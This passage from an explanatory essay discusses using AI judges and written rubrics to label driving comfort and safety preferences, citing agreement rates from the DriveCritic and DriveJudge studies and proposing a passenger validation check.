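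An AI model has learned from a great deal of human writing and many images, so it may capture things about good driving that a rule misses and people can't easily state. But its labels reflect what it has learned to treat as comfortable, and its mistakes are likely to follow a pattern. Unlike a passenger's random mistakes, these would not average out over many answers. Suppose an AI judge agrees with the passenger on 80% of pairs, and the other 20% are all the pairs in which a gentler ride takes longer. Training on more of its labels would only make the network favor the faster ride more strongly in those pairs. Theiner and colleagues' virtual judge had the same weakness, but they designed the search so that a passenger could later overrule the judge.

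Safety labels can sometimes come from recorded events. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) takes some of its comparisons from records of crashes and near-crashes, and treats moments closer to the danger as riskier than earlier ones. Comfort has no similar event to supply labels, except perhaps a passenger being sick.

### Written guidelines and measured agreement

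A substitute doesn't have to share the passenger's reasons if its choices match his often enough, and engineers can measure how often they match. *DriveCritic* gives the clearest figure for driving. Its main author labelled 1,166 test pairs, each with a human driver's path and an alternative. In 503 of the pairs, the alternative made noticeably more progress and neither path had any other fault under the rule. The author wrote a labelling guideline and kept refining it. When the team gave GPT-5 instructions condensed from the part about these pairs, its choices matched the author's labels 82% of the time. Always choosing the human driver's path would have matched them 60% of the time.

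Such a guideline, or *rubric*, is an attempt to state part of a tacit standard. Its writer could judge many of the pairs before having a complete rule for them, and could correct the guideline when it led to an answer that looked wrong. A guideline can also include conditions that are hard to put in a formula. For example, an AI judge can apply "slower is better if the pedestrian seems about to step out" without anyone defining "seems about to". This partly answers the objection about written standards, because the writing can be much closer to how people actually judge.

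The 82% is limited evidence because there was only one annotator and the team dropped pairs that were too ambiguous. The team also checked that every label followed the guideline, so the figure partly measures how well GPT-5 follows instructions rather than how well the guideline captures what people want. Labels from people who had never read the guideline would make a better test.

Song and colleagues also trained a smaller judge of their own, which matched 76% of the labels. Always choosing the human driver's path would have matched 78% across the whole test set. The judge couldn't apply this rule because its input didn't identify the human's path, but an engineer with the recordings can, and the team used the rule for more than half of their training pairs.

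A later paper, *DriveJudge* (2026), tests an AI judge that can consult written rules when needed. The paper uses 862 of the *DriveCritic* pairs, after removing more ambiguous ones, but describes the labels as generated by GPT-4 and verified by people. If that is right, the judge's agreement with the labels is partly agreement between two AI models.

Song's team set comfort aside as subjective and hard to judge by eye, so none of this is evidence about comfort. Their images mark the car's position every half second. Calculating jerk from four such positions requires taking differences three times and dividing by 0.5³. If each position is off by 10 centimetres, the jerk can be wrong by as much as 6.4 m/s³, more than any of the published comfort limits. The engineer could instead give the judge the measured acceleration as numbers. But then the guideline would have to specify how much jerk matters,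 and the people in the Delft simulator disagreed even about whether more jerk was worse.

She could find out how far to trust such a judge by having passengers ride through a sample of the pairs and measuring how often they agree with it. With 400 comparisons and 80% agreement, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, or somewhat more because each passenger answers many times. At 30 comparisons each, that takes 14 passengers instead of 3,400. She should compare the agreement rate with how often passengers agree with themselves, and examine the disagreements separately for anything they have in common. She would also have to repeat the check after training, using paths that the new network produces, because those are the paths passengers will experience.
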